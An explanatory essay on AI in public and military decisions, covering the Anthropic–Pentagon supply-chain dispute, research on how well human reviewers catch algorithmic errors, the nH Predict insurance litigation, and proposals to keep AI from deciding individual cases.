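While governments argued about a treaty, Anthropic tried to set limits by contract. Its contract with the Pentagon was worth $200 million, and no other leading AI developer had put its models on the government's classified networks before it did, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude model for every lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except those two, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

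The Pentagon feared that Claude's built-in restrictions could make it fail during an operation that the department considered lawful and permitted by the contract. There is also a democratic argument for its position, because voters can remove a president and a court martial can try an officer, but neither has power over a company's executives.

Anthropic's side can answer that what is lawful may not be acceptable. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, explained the surveillance problem in an interview with Persuasion. The government generally needs a warrant to wiretap someone, but it can often buy personal data from companies, and analysing data it already has does not count as surveillance under the relevant national security laws. Until recently, human analysts were too expensive for the government to follow ordinary people this way. AI could remove that obstacle without any change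 in the law.

In early March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. The designation went further than cancelling the contract, which would have ended only the department's own use of Claude.

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set one aside because its statute concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company openly enforcing its contract. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, under a statute that covers attempts to "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions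 into Claude counted as such an attempt. They had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026) but considered its motives irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

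In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The court does not appear to have decided yet, and the second designation remains in force. Other federal agencies may still use Claude under the ruling.

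Neither court decided whether a person must approve an attack. Even if Anthropic wins, its contract terms will bind only customers who choose Claude. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* notes that in May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put AI on its classified networks. With that many suppliers, the Pentagon can replace one whose conditions it dislikes, but a statute would apply whichever model it used.

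### How a supplier can shape an officer's choices

The dispute prompted Wei and Shu (2026) to ask, in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, what a state must control if it uses commercial models. They define decision sovereignty as authority over six things: which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles a task, which version runs, what the system refuses or refers to a superior, what records it keeps, and who gives final approval. Having an officer approve every action covers only the last of these.

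Suppose an officer approves strikes from a list that a commercial model has drawn up. Wei and Shu identify five ways in which the model's supplier could influence her choices without having any authority over her. The last column applies them to this example.

| Pathway | What happens | Possible effect on the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy injection | The supplier builds limits into the model or its terms of service | Some options never reach her |
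| Version drift | The supplier updates the model or its safety filters | The same intelligence produces a different list from last month's |
| Withdrawal leverage | The supplier can suspend access or raise the price | Her superiors avoid choices that might cost them the model |
| Audit asymmetry | Only the supplier can see much of how the system works | She cannot find out why a target is missing |
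| Normative drift | Staff adapt to what the product does well | Her unit treats the model's habits as normal practice |

She can reject anything on the list, but she cannot choose an alternative that she never sees. None of this requires bad intentions on the supplier's part. Wei and Shu propose a system with six layers, in which the state can replace any model without losing its own rules and records:

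1. An input layer records where information came from and how uncertain it is.
2. One or more commercial or government models produce summaries, warnings and options.
3. A layer under state control chooses the model for each task and switches to another if necessary.
4. A review layer applies the state's own restrictions and requires human review.
5. An authorisation layer blocks consequential actions until a designated person or institution approves them.
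6. An audit layer logs the model version, the prompts, any human intervention and the outcome, and lets staff return to an earlier version.

Nobody appears to have tested the design. Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual, report no experiments and withhold the proprietary methods they base it on. They usefully suggest that buyers check whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The order to remove Claude within 180 days put the Pentagon in roughly that position.

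The software layers around a model can block or redirect its output, but they cannot reliably make it do what its training leads it to refuse. If the model refuses a task, the state would have to switch models, which helps only if another supplier offers one without the same restriction.

The design also protects the state from its suppliers, but it gives people less protection from the state. A government that controlled every restriction could remove a supplier's ban on autonomous weapons. Wei and Shu insist that a model's output must never trigger force directly, but the government would own the layer that enforces this rule and could rewrite it.

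## Does a human reviewer change the outcome?

Any law that requires human review assumes that the reviewer will catch at least some of the software's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" involvement. The 41 texts rarely cite evidence that review protects anyone, and the research they do cite is usually about people relying too heavily on algorithms.

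Green concluded that most people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. He also warned that a reviewer can make a faulty system look safe and then take the blame for its errors. He based his conclusion on his own reading of the research, not a statistical analysis, and the studies he read predate today's generative AI. More recent evidence supports much of his case but shows that some reviewers improve decisions.

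### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer can correct one of the system's errors, but she can also overturn a decision that was right. Let *e* be the share of cases the system gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer detects and corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overrides. The final error rate is then:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

A human reviewer can miss the system's errors and can add new ones by overriding correct decisions. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a system decides 100,000 disability claims and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. Officials review every claim, detect 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly override 2 per cent of the correct decisions. They correct 2,000 of the system's 5,000 errors but introduce 1,900 new ones. That leaves 4,900 errors, only 100 fewer than before, and an error rate of 4.9 per cent. At ten minutes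 a claim, the reviews take about 16,700 staff hours, or 167 hours for each error in the net reduction.

| Change to the example | *e* | *d* | *f* | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% | 2% | 5,000 | 4,900 |
| Officials detect twice as many errors | 5% | 80% | 2% | 5,000 | 2,900 |
| Officials make a quarter as many wrongful overrides | 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 3,475 |
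| Both improvements | 5% | 80% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 1,475 |
| The system is worse | 20% | 40% | 2% | 20,000 | 13,600 |
| The system is better | 1% | 40% | 2% | 1,000 | 2,580 |

In the last row, officials who were slightly useful before more than double the number of errors. They have fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to wrongly override, though they are no worse at their job. When the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, it makes 19 correct decisions for every error, so review reduces errors only if officials are more than 19 times as likely to override an error as a correct decision. At 1 per cent, they must be more than 99 times as likely.

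Real officials might do even worse in that last row, because people tend to miss things that are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

Reviewing fewer claims can work better. Suppose the system can identify difficult claims, and the hardest tenth contains half of its errors. Among those 10,000 claims, the same officials would correct 1,000 errors and spoil 150 correct decisions. The total number of errors would fall to 4,150 after about 1,700 hours of work, a tenth of the time needed to review every claim. But the system can also make errors on claims it classifies as easy. It may put the disability applicant's claim in that group because it lacks the information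 her form leaves out. Officials would also have to check a random sample of the easy claims to find such errors.

The formula counts every error equally, but a legislature doesn't have to. If officials review only refusals, each one they wrongly overturn means that someone who doesn't qualify gets paid. Many people would accept several of those mistakes to prevent one disabled person from losing her income.

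### Reviewers in experiments

Automation bias lowers *d* in two ways. A person may overlook a problem because the system raised no alert (an omission error) or follow bad advice despite evidence against it (a commission error). Experts make both kinds of error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

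Training people to use AI critically doesn't necessarily stop them from following its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI critically. All of them could consult a chatbot's advice on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small, and the doctors could not examine patients, which might have revealed the chatbot's errors.

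Reliance can also grow with use. Spatola reports that people in his experiments came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. This reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance. His summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the mechanism is plausible but its strength is unclear. If he is right, an agency that tests its reviewers when they start using a system will overestimate how many errors they catch later.

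Officials also override algorithms wrongly, and this affects some groups more than others. Green cites studies from several American jurisdictions in which judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release. Judges also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. By contrast, London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. A rule that simply tells officials to use their discretion corrects neither wrongful overrides nor excessive trust.

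*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95 per cent of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is the arrangement most laws on human review are designed for.

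People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results are spread), but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, adding AI improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54.

In one experiment, people's overrides of an AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people using the AI 69 per cent. When they had to identify birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and people using the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

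In *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found much the same pattern in almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results allowed a comparison with the AI alone, and in those the combination averaged 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between studies, so neither average predicts what would happen in a particular benefits office.

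These averages have different implications depending on what an agency does now. If officials decide claims unaided, giving them a good system will probably reduce their errors. If the agency already has a system that is more accurate than its officials, requiring them to approve each decision may increase errors. A legislature may have other reasons to require approval, but it shouldn't promise that approval will improve accuracy.

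### When the scores were wrong in Allegheny County

People in an experiment know that researchers are watching and that nobody will be hurt. A computer fault in Pennsylvania let researchers see what reviewers did when the consequences were real. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave the workers a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool also labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

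The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some inputs, often by reading a zero where the records contained something else. Most scores were still right or nearly right. The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the workers saw and what they did. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those where the workers had no choice.

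The workers took the tool seriously. They investigated about 45 per cent of referrals both before and after it arrived, but among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. They also used their own judgment. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases in which the true score was higher, and only around 30 per cent of the others. After visiting the families, social workers accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, against 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that the call workers had noticed real risks.

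They were worse at overriding scores that were too high. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases with the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake, so they overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken labels and somewhat under 34 per cent of the correct ones. Overriding a correct label was not necessarily an error, because the score measured only some of the relevant risks. If it always were, that ratio would be disastrous by the formula above. A worker might reasonably decline to investigate a high-scoring family because of what the caller said or because a colleague had visited recently.

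For this reason, the study does not give reliable values for *d* and *f*. The "true" score was only the score the model would have produced with the right inputs, and nobody knows what social workers would have found in the families they never visited. The study is still strong evidence that reviewers do not always defer to software. These workers corrected many errors without knowing that the tool was faulty, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to do so.

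### The nH Predict case

In spring 2022, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle. His Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealth, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate now leads a class action, filed in November 2023, over a program called nH Predict.

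The program compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long he will stay in a nursing facility and where he will go afterwards. Both sides accept this but disagree about whether the estimate decides when the insurer stops paying.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the insurer's account. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals. They can approve care but cannot refuse it. A coordinator who can't establish that a patient still needs the facility refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all doctors. The director reviews the patient's clinical information and decides without relying on the nH Predict program. Coordinators use the program to plan discharges and to help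 choose when they will next review whether a patient should stay.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the patients allege that the program replaced the doctors' judgement. They say that employees had to follow its estimates or risk dismissal, and that patients who appeal win more than 90 per cent of the time. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For an average stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is about five hours.

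The figure for appeals doesn't show how often the software was wrong, although news reports have called it a "90 per cent error rate". Only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, according to the complaint, and those with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to appeal. A successful appeal also shows that the insurer's process as a whole went wrong, but not whether the program, the coordinator or the doctor caused the error.

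Even if UnitedHealth's account is entirely accurate, the program could still lead to more refusals. Doctors can refuse only the cases that coordinators refer to them, and the program helps determine when coordinators look for a reason to refer a case. Suppose, as an illustration, that doctors wrongly refuse one in ten of the eligible patients they review. If each patient is reviewed once, 10 in 100 wrongly lose their care. If an early predicted discharge date leads to three reviews instead of one, and the doctors' mistakes are independent, about 27 in 100 wrongly lose it. Doctors would have made every refusal, possibly without ever seeing the prediction. A target for keeping stays close to the predicted length would increase the effect, because coordinators would have a reason to keep referring patients who stayed longer.

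In February 2025 the court allowed the patients to proceed on two contract claims and dismissed the others because federal Medicare law overrides them. The insurer had promised in its own documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions". The court therefore has to determine whether people made the decisions.

The latest substantive ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical directors, which should show whether the alleged targets existed and how managers enforced them. It does not have to hand over the source code. The judge noted a Senate investigation's finding that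 UnitedHealth's refusals of post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That timing alone can't show that the software caused the increase, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

She left open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no ruling on that question. The May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota would have the case ready for trial around 6 December 2027, but the court has since issued further scheduling orders.

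### What helps a reviewer

Access to independent evidence has the best support from the field among the conditions that might improve review. In Allegheny County the fault corrupted the scores but not the underlying records, which the call workers could read, and the workers had also heard the calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the workers' success. They also credit the time the workers had to look and their experience of making these decisions before the tool existed, which newer staff would lack (a later section discusses the loss of skill). The researchers studied past decisions, so they could not test any of these explanations separately. If the records themselves had been wrong, they would have misled both the workers and the tool.

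An explanation from the system is a weaker aid, since it comes from the source that the reviewer is supposed to check. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor telling people how confident the AI was made a significant difference. In a 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though the studies that used them may have differed in other ways. A Stanford analysis that Spatola cites may help reconcile the two results. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a good reason to check. In the disability case, a link to the sentence in the consultant's report that the system relied on would be easier to check than a page of weighted factors.

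Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the output has a mixed record. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them answer first. With 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were no slower, so delay is a poor reason to reject the practice. However, they agreed with the AI less often whether or not it was right. In the formula's terms, judging first may raise both *d* and *f*, which is worthwhile only if the system makes enough errors or the reviewers are good enough.

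Longer reviews generally do cost more. Earlier studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggest that people rely too much on software when they are under time pressure or the task is complex. In the example of 100,000 claims, doubling each review to 20 minutes would take another 16,700 hours. If that also doubled the detection rate to 80 per cent, officials would correct 2,000 more errors, with a little over eight hours of extra review for each. An agency might well think it worth a day's work to put a wrong decision right. But the detection rate won't rise if the official spends the extra ten minutes rereading the same summary, so more time is most useful when she also has evidence to look into.

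Managers can measure how well their reviewers perform by mixing test cases with known answers into the queue. If an agency plants 200 wrong recommendations over several months and its officials catch 80, its estimate of *d* is 40 per cent, give or take about seven percentage points. The agency also has to plant correct recommendations, or officials could score perfectly by rejecting everything. It needs more correct recommendations than wrong ones because wrongful overrides are rare and matter so much.

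Planting test cases among real ones may also keep reviewers alert. Airports already project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) reduced the number of missed targets by giving people regular short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback. That study tested visual search, so an agency would need to check whether the method also works for officials who review files of medical reports. Test cases would also show whether people can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, which Spatola recommends testing.

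The way managers judge their staff can make human review ineffective. An official who will face discipline for departing from a prediction has little reason to look for errors in it, however much time and evidence she has. The clearest example is the alleged target at naviHealth, but the allegation is unproven and no one has yet measured the target's effect on patients. Experiments suggest that accuracy or overall performance would be a better measure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to account for either one. A quota for overriding predictions would be no better than a target for following them, since officials could meet it by overriding correct ones.

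Agencies can also give the official part of the work to do, rather than only a finished answer to check. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of a task. The evidence is still limited, and the researchers warn that this comparison cannot establish cause. Their 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, and the small average gain could have been due to chance. For the disability claim, the software could gather the records and check the dates, and the official could telephone the applicant and decide whether she can "reliably" walk the distance. The official would then have no recommendation to defer to on the question that most needs human judgement.

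## Which proposals would keep AI out of the decision altogether?

Agencies that let software gather the records but leave the judgement to an official usually do so by choice. Two proposals from 2026 would require something similar. One would bar public bodies from letting AI assess individuals at all. The other would allow AI to help but reserve a class of decisions for people, however good the software becomes.

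### Software that may only show patterns

The stricter proposal comes from Christopher Hunt Robertson, an independent scholar and historical biographer who once worked as a disability services adviser in Pennsylvania's civil service. In a self-published series called *Non-Agentic Civic AI*, he would let public bodies use AI to preserve records, translate material and show patterns across large groups. He would bar it from scoring individuals, recommending outcomes or triggering enforcement. The slogan quoted earlier, "AI illuminates. Humans judge. Lawful institutions decide," is also his.

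Robertson uses "agentic" more broadly than most writers on AI, who usually mean a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions without needing approval for each one. He also counts software that only ranks, routes or recommends, because its output can determine which cases officials look at and which options they see first. By his definition, the program that recommends refusing the disability benefit is agentic even if it cannot send the refusal letter.

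Robertson sets fifty yes-or-no tests, which he calls gates, for any AI system that would become part of a democracy's civic infrastructure. The gates fall into six groups.

| Gates | Subject | One of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Democratic permission | Did a lawful process authorise the system, and can it withdraw permission? |
| 7–13 | Need and proportion | Does independent evidence show that the public problem exists? |
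| 14–24 | Operation | Can courts and independent auditors examine the system fully? |
| 25–33 | Moral judgement | Does the AI only describe, analyse or make things visible? |
| 34–43 | Future misuse | Are there clear legal procedures for dismantling the system? |
| 44–50 | Final checks | Can the public verify that the system cannot replace human authority? |

A single "No" bars the system, whatever its benefits. Robertson calls the gates a "refusal technology". He expects that if officials could weigh a failed test against a system's usefulness, supporters would argue for one exception after another. He compares the gates to the limits that free societies place on warrantless surveillance.

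This defence is persuasive for a test such as Gate 37 (whether the system refuses all domestic political surveillance). Many other gates are matters of degree, such as whether the system is proportionate to the hazard (Gate 13) or whether a future government would find it difficult to turn into a weapon (Gate 35). Reasonable reviewers could disagree about either, and one mistaken "No" would be enough to reject a good system. If a good system had a 95 per cent chance of passing each gate, and the results were independent, it would have about an 8 per cent chance of passing all fifty. Even at 99 per cent, the chance would be about 60 per cent. The gates overlap, so the real odds would be better, but they would depend heavily on who answers the questions, which Robertson does not specify.

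Gate 49 requires a system to counter the "Six Rings", Robertson's name for pressures such as polarisation and overwhelmed institutions that he thinks weaken democracies. This requirement suits his main project, an observatory for digital threats from abroad, but he offers the gates as a standard for all civic AI. A public display of where refusals of disability claims are rising would fail Gate 49, although it is the kind of tool he wants governments to have. But a benefits agency could avoid the gates altogether by claiming that its scoring software is an office tool and not civic infrastructure.

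Permanent rules would still apply to a system that passed. It could not hand its functions to an AI system that had not passed, and it would hold no public office or discretion. Every output would carry a timestamp and a unique identifier and go into a permanent archive, the Civic Visibility Ledger, which would label the system's findings but never individual citizens. An agency could adopt the ledger without the rest of the scheme to help courts or auditors find out what officials had seen before they changed a policy.

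Robertson also proposes a Democratic Civic Impact Statement, modelled on the environmental impact statements that many governments require before large building projects. Before a major public decision, the responsible institutions would have to publish how they expect it to affect different groups, now and later. AI would supply continuous background analysis, but neither the analysis nor the statement would be binding. For example, if a benefits agency planned to demand more recent medical evidence, the statement might show that people in areas with long waits for a consultant would lose most. Ministers could still go ahead, but they could not later claim that they had not been warned. The statement would do little for applicants the agency had already refused.

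No government or standards body appears to have adopted Robertson's gates, so nobody knows how they would work in practice. Robertson posted them on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers vote on contributions, and asked for criticism of their strictness, realism and pass-or-fail form. The post drew no recorded comments, and in February 2026 his profile showed a score of minus 28, though forum votes are a poor measure of an argument.

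### Decisions that need a person present

The other proposal has more academic support. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles for "digital statecraft", the practice of governing digital systems and governing with them. The tenth is the Non-Delegable Core, an idea Engin and Hand introduced in *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025). The 2026 paper has 17 authors, including officials from several governments writing in a personal capacity. Its argument is conceptual and uses no new data.

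A decision belongs to the core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or a moral judgement that depends on context and that nobody can fully specify in advance. Engin and colleagues give welfare determinations, bail decisions and child protection referrals as examples. They argue that software cannot legitimately make these decisions, for three reasons:

1. Somebody must bear responsibility for the decision, and others must be able to punish, remove or overrule that person. Logs and audits allow people to inspect what software did, but they do not make the software responsible.
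2. Public authority must pass through an unbroken chain between the people and whoever decides for them. If the chain ends in software, it has not reached anyone.
3. Somebody must go on answering for the consequences, including those that nobody could have foreseen.

Engin and colleagues conclude that a person must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding", and that supervising from a distance or reviewing the result afterwards is not enough. Better software cannot change this, because all three reasons concern who answers for a decision rather than its quality. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom, but Engin and colleagues' objection would apply even to a machine that had both.

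They also describe an accountability-capability paradox, in which better performance makes a system harder to second-guess and increases the pressure to defer to it. Their example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme in which the government gradually removed human review from automated debt notices sent to people on benefits. Hundreds of thousands of the debts proved unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. Robodebt shows the danger of removing human reviewers, but it is a poor example of the paradox because the system was not very capable. It assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly across the year.

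Engin and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people already decide when they write the rules that software follows. They reply that decisions in the core are those for which no rule written in advance is adequate, so the rule-makers' authority does not extend to the result. This reply works well for the woman whose condition varies from week to week, because nobody had settled what "reliably" meant for her, but less well for a claim that fails because the applicant is below the minimum age. Refusing that claim may also affect a fundamental right, which alone would put the decision in the core, even though the rule leaves nothing to judge.

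Another objection is that a second AI system could check the first. Those who would keep AI out of the decision reply that this only lengthens the chain of authority, which still ends in software. A second system might catch many errors, but it would not make anyone accountable for those that remain.

Engin and colleagues think the strongest objection is that good software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this and want governments to have those advantages, but insist that the software improves the decision without making anyone accountable for it. An opponent could still ask why an accountable person has to be present each time. In the older system of government that Engin and colleagues describe, a minister answered to parliament for every decision made under her authority, though she never saw most of them. They could reply that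 a civil servant had been present and could explain what happened. That is a good practical reason to want an official in each case, but it doesn't prove that authority is illegitimate without one.

The core also has a collective form, for harms that appear only across many decisions. Engin and colleagues' main example is online content moderation, where removing one post may matter little but millions of removals can narrow public debate. Because nobody could be present for each decision, Engin and colleagues call for institutions that continuously monitor the overall pattern and have the power to correct it, with software helping to find what people should examine.

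### The benefit refusal under both proposals

Robertson's rule would bar the software in all three versions of the disability refusal. This includes the version in which an official reads the whole file and telephones the applicant, because the software has still recommended an outcome for an individual. Engin and colleagues' proposal would allow that version, since the official makes the decision herself. It would not allow the version in which an official clears 140 files a day, because they regard deferring to the software as delegation "by another name". It would also rule out the version in which an official sets a policy and leaves the software to apply it. A full appeal before a human tribunal would not make that version acceptable, because a human would become involved in the case only after the software had decided it.

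Robertson's position on letting software organise one applicant's medical records is less clear. His proposals for civic infrastructure let AI identify only patterns across groups. However, his essay on smaller local uses, *Optimizing Moral Capacity Before Civic A.I. Micro Moral Alignment* (2025), allows AI to point out risks and clarify trade-offs in a particular situation, as long as a person or institution can say "This was my judgment." A program that warned the official of a risk that the applicant's form was unreliable would come very close to scoring her.

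Engin and colleagues do not distinguish refusals from approvals, which leaves a different gap. A welfare determination can be either, so read literally, their proposal would stop an agency from letting software approve even the simplest claims. But an approval coerces nobody, and the agency can usually correct a mistaken one. Requiring an official to be present for approvals would mainly make eligible people wait longer for their money.

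### What they would forbid that the law now allows

California's laws apply to employers and health insurers, while both proposals are mainly about public power. The table therefore treats those laws as if they covered a benefits agency.

| Use of software | Current rules that allow it | Robertson | Engin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a claim alone, with human review on request | EU, if a law authorises it with safeguards; Canada at Levels I and II | Forbidden | Forbidden |
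| Recommends a refusal, which an official then decides | EU; Canada at all levels; California, with the required review | Forbidden | Allowed if the official does not simply defer |
| Scores applicants to choose whom officials examine first | EU and Canada, with conditions | Forbidden | Not settled |
| Approves a claim alone | EU, if a law authorises it with safeguards; Canada at Levels I and II; apparently California's SB 1120 | Forbidden | Apparently forbidden |

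Canada's directive comes closest to the Non-Delegable Core, but a department can sometimes report enough precautions to lower a system to a level where the system may decide alone. Engin and colleagues would not allow that, because precautions do not change the kind of decision being made. They would also reject the EU's usual remedy, in which a person intervenes after software has decided. They criticise the AI Act for basing duties on risk without asking whether regulators can enforce them, and they criticise human-in-the-loop rules for treating a person's formal presence as accountability.

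Engin and colleagues' own wording could have the same problem if a legislature copied it. An agency could argue that an official with three minutes for each file is "present in the act of deciding". They clearly mean more than that, but they set no minimum time and, unlike California's SB 1120, do not list the evidence the official must read.

### Choosing which pattern to show

Robertson's plan depends on a clear difference between showing people something and telling them what to do. The main difficulty is that somebody has to choose what to show. The invented figures below cover disability refusals at two offices for people with stable conditions and people whose conditions vary from week to week.

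| | Stable conditions | Variable conditions | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| North office | 160 of 800 refused (20%) | 140 of 200 refused (70%) | 300 of 1,000 refused (30%) |
| South office | 60 of 400 refused (15%) | 360 of 600 refused (60%) | 420 of 1,000 refused (42%) |
| Both offices | 220 of 1,200 refused (18%) | 500 of 800 refused (62.5%) | 720 of 2,000 refused (36%) |

A display of the last column would make the South office look harsh, and a manager might send inspectors there. If the display also separated the two kinds of condition, the North office would look harsher, because it refuses a larger share of the people in each group. The South office has the higher overall refusal rate only because it receives more of the claims that both offices usually refuse. A display that left out the offices would draw attention to the rule, and to what "reliably" means for people whose health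 varies. All three displays are accurate, and none scores an individual or recommends anything, but whoever chose between them would largely determine what the agency investigated.

Patterns can also affect a single case. If officials see a chart showing that claims based on fatigue have tripled, they may doubt the next applicant who reports fatigue, even though the software has never assessed her.

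Robertson himself warns that whoever controls the interpretation of public life also controls what looks like a threat or an acceptable cost. He proposes that several independent institutions produce assessments with different AI models and publish them side by side, along with their uncertainties. Gate 36 likewise requires that no single authority dominate the interpretation. With the figures above, one institution might group claims by office and another by condition, and officials would see from the disagreement that the grouping matters. This would not help if every institution used the same agency records and those records never noted whose condition varied. Robertson has asked public servants which design rules would stop a display from quietly becoming a ranking or a recommendation, so he seems to regard the problem as unsolved.

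The difficulty also affects the monitoring that Engin and colleagues want. They expect software to flag matters that need human judgement, so people would have to notice what it had left out. Engin and colleagues acknowledge that even well-designed institutions depend on a culture in which people are willing to challenge the software's output, but they do not explain how anyone would challenge an omission.

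### What a ban on recommendations would cost

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people who used AI generally did better than people working alone. Under Robertson's rule, an agency whose officials now decide unaided would give up much of that likely gain. He grants that systems which rank and recommend may be valuable during backlogs and emergencies, but replies that usefulness does not amount to permission, and that seeing problems earlier gives institutions more time to use their own judgement. Early warning might prevent a backlog, but it would not help officials judge the claims in front of them more accurately. Robertson does not appear to have answered this objection.

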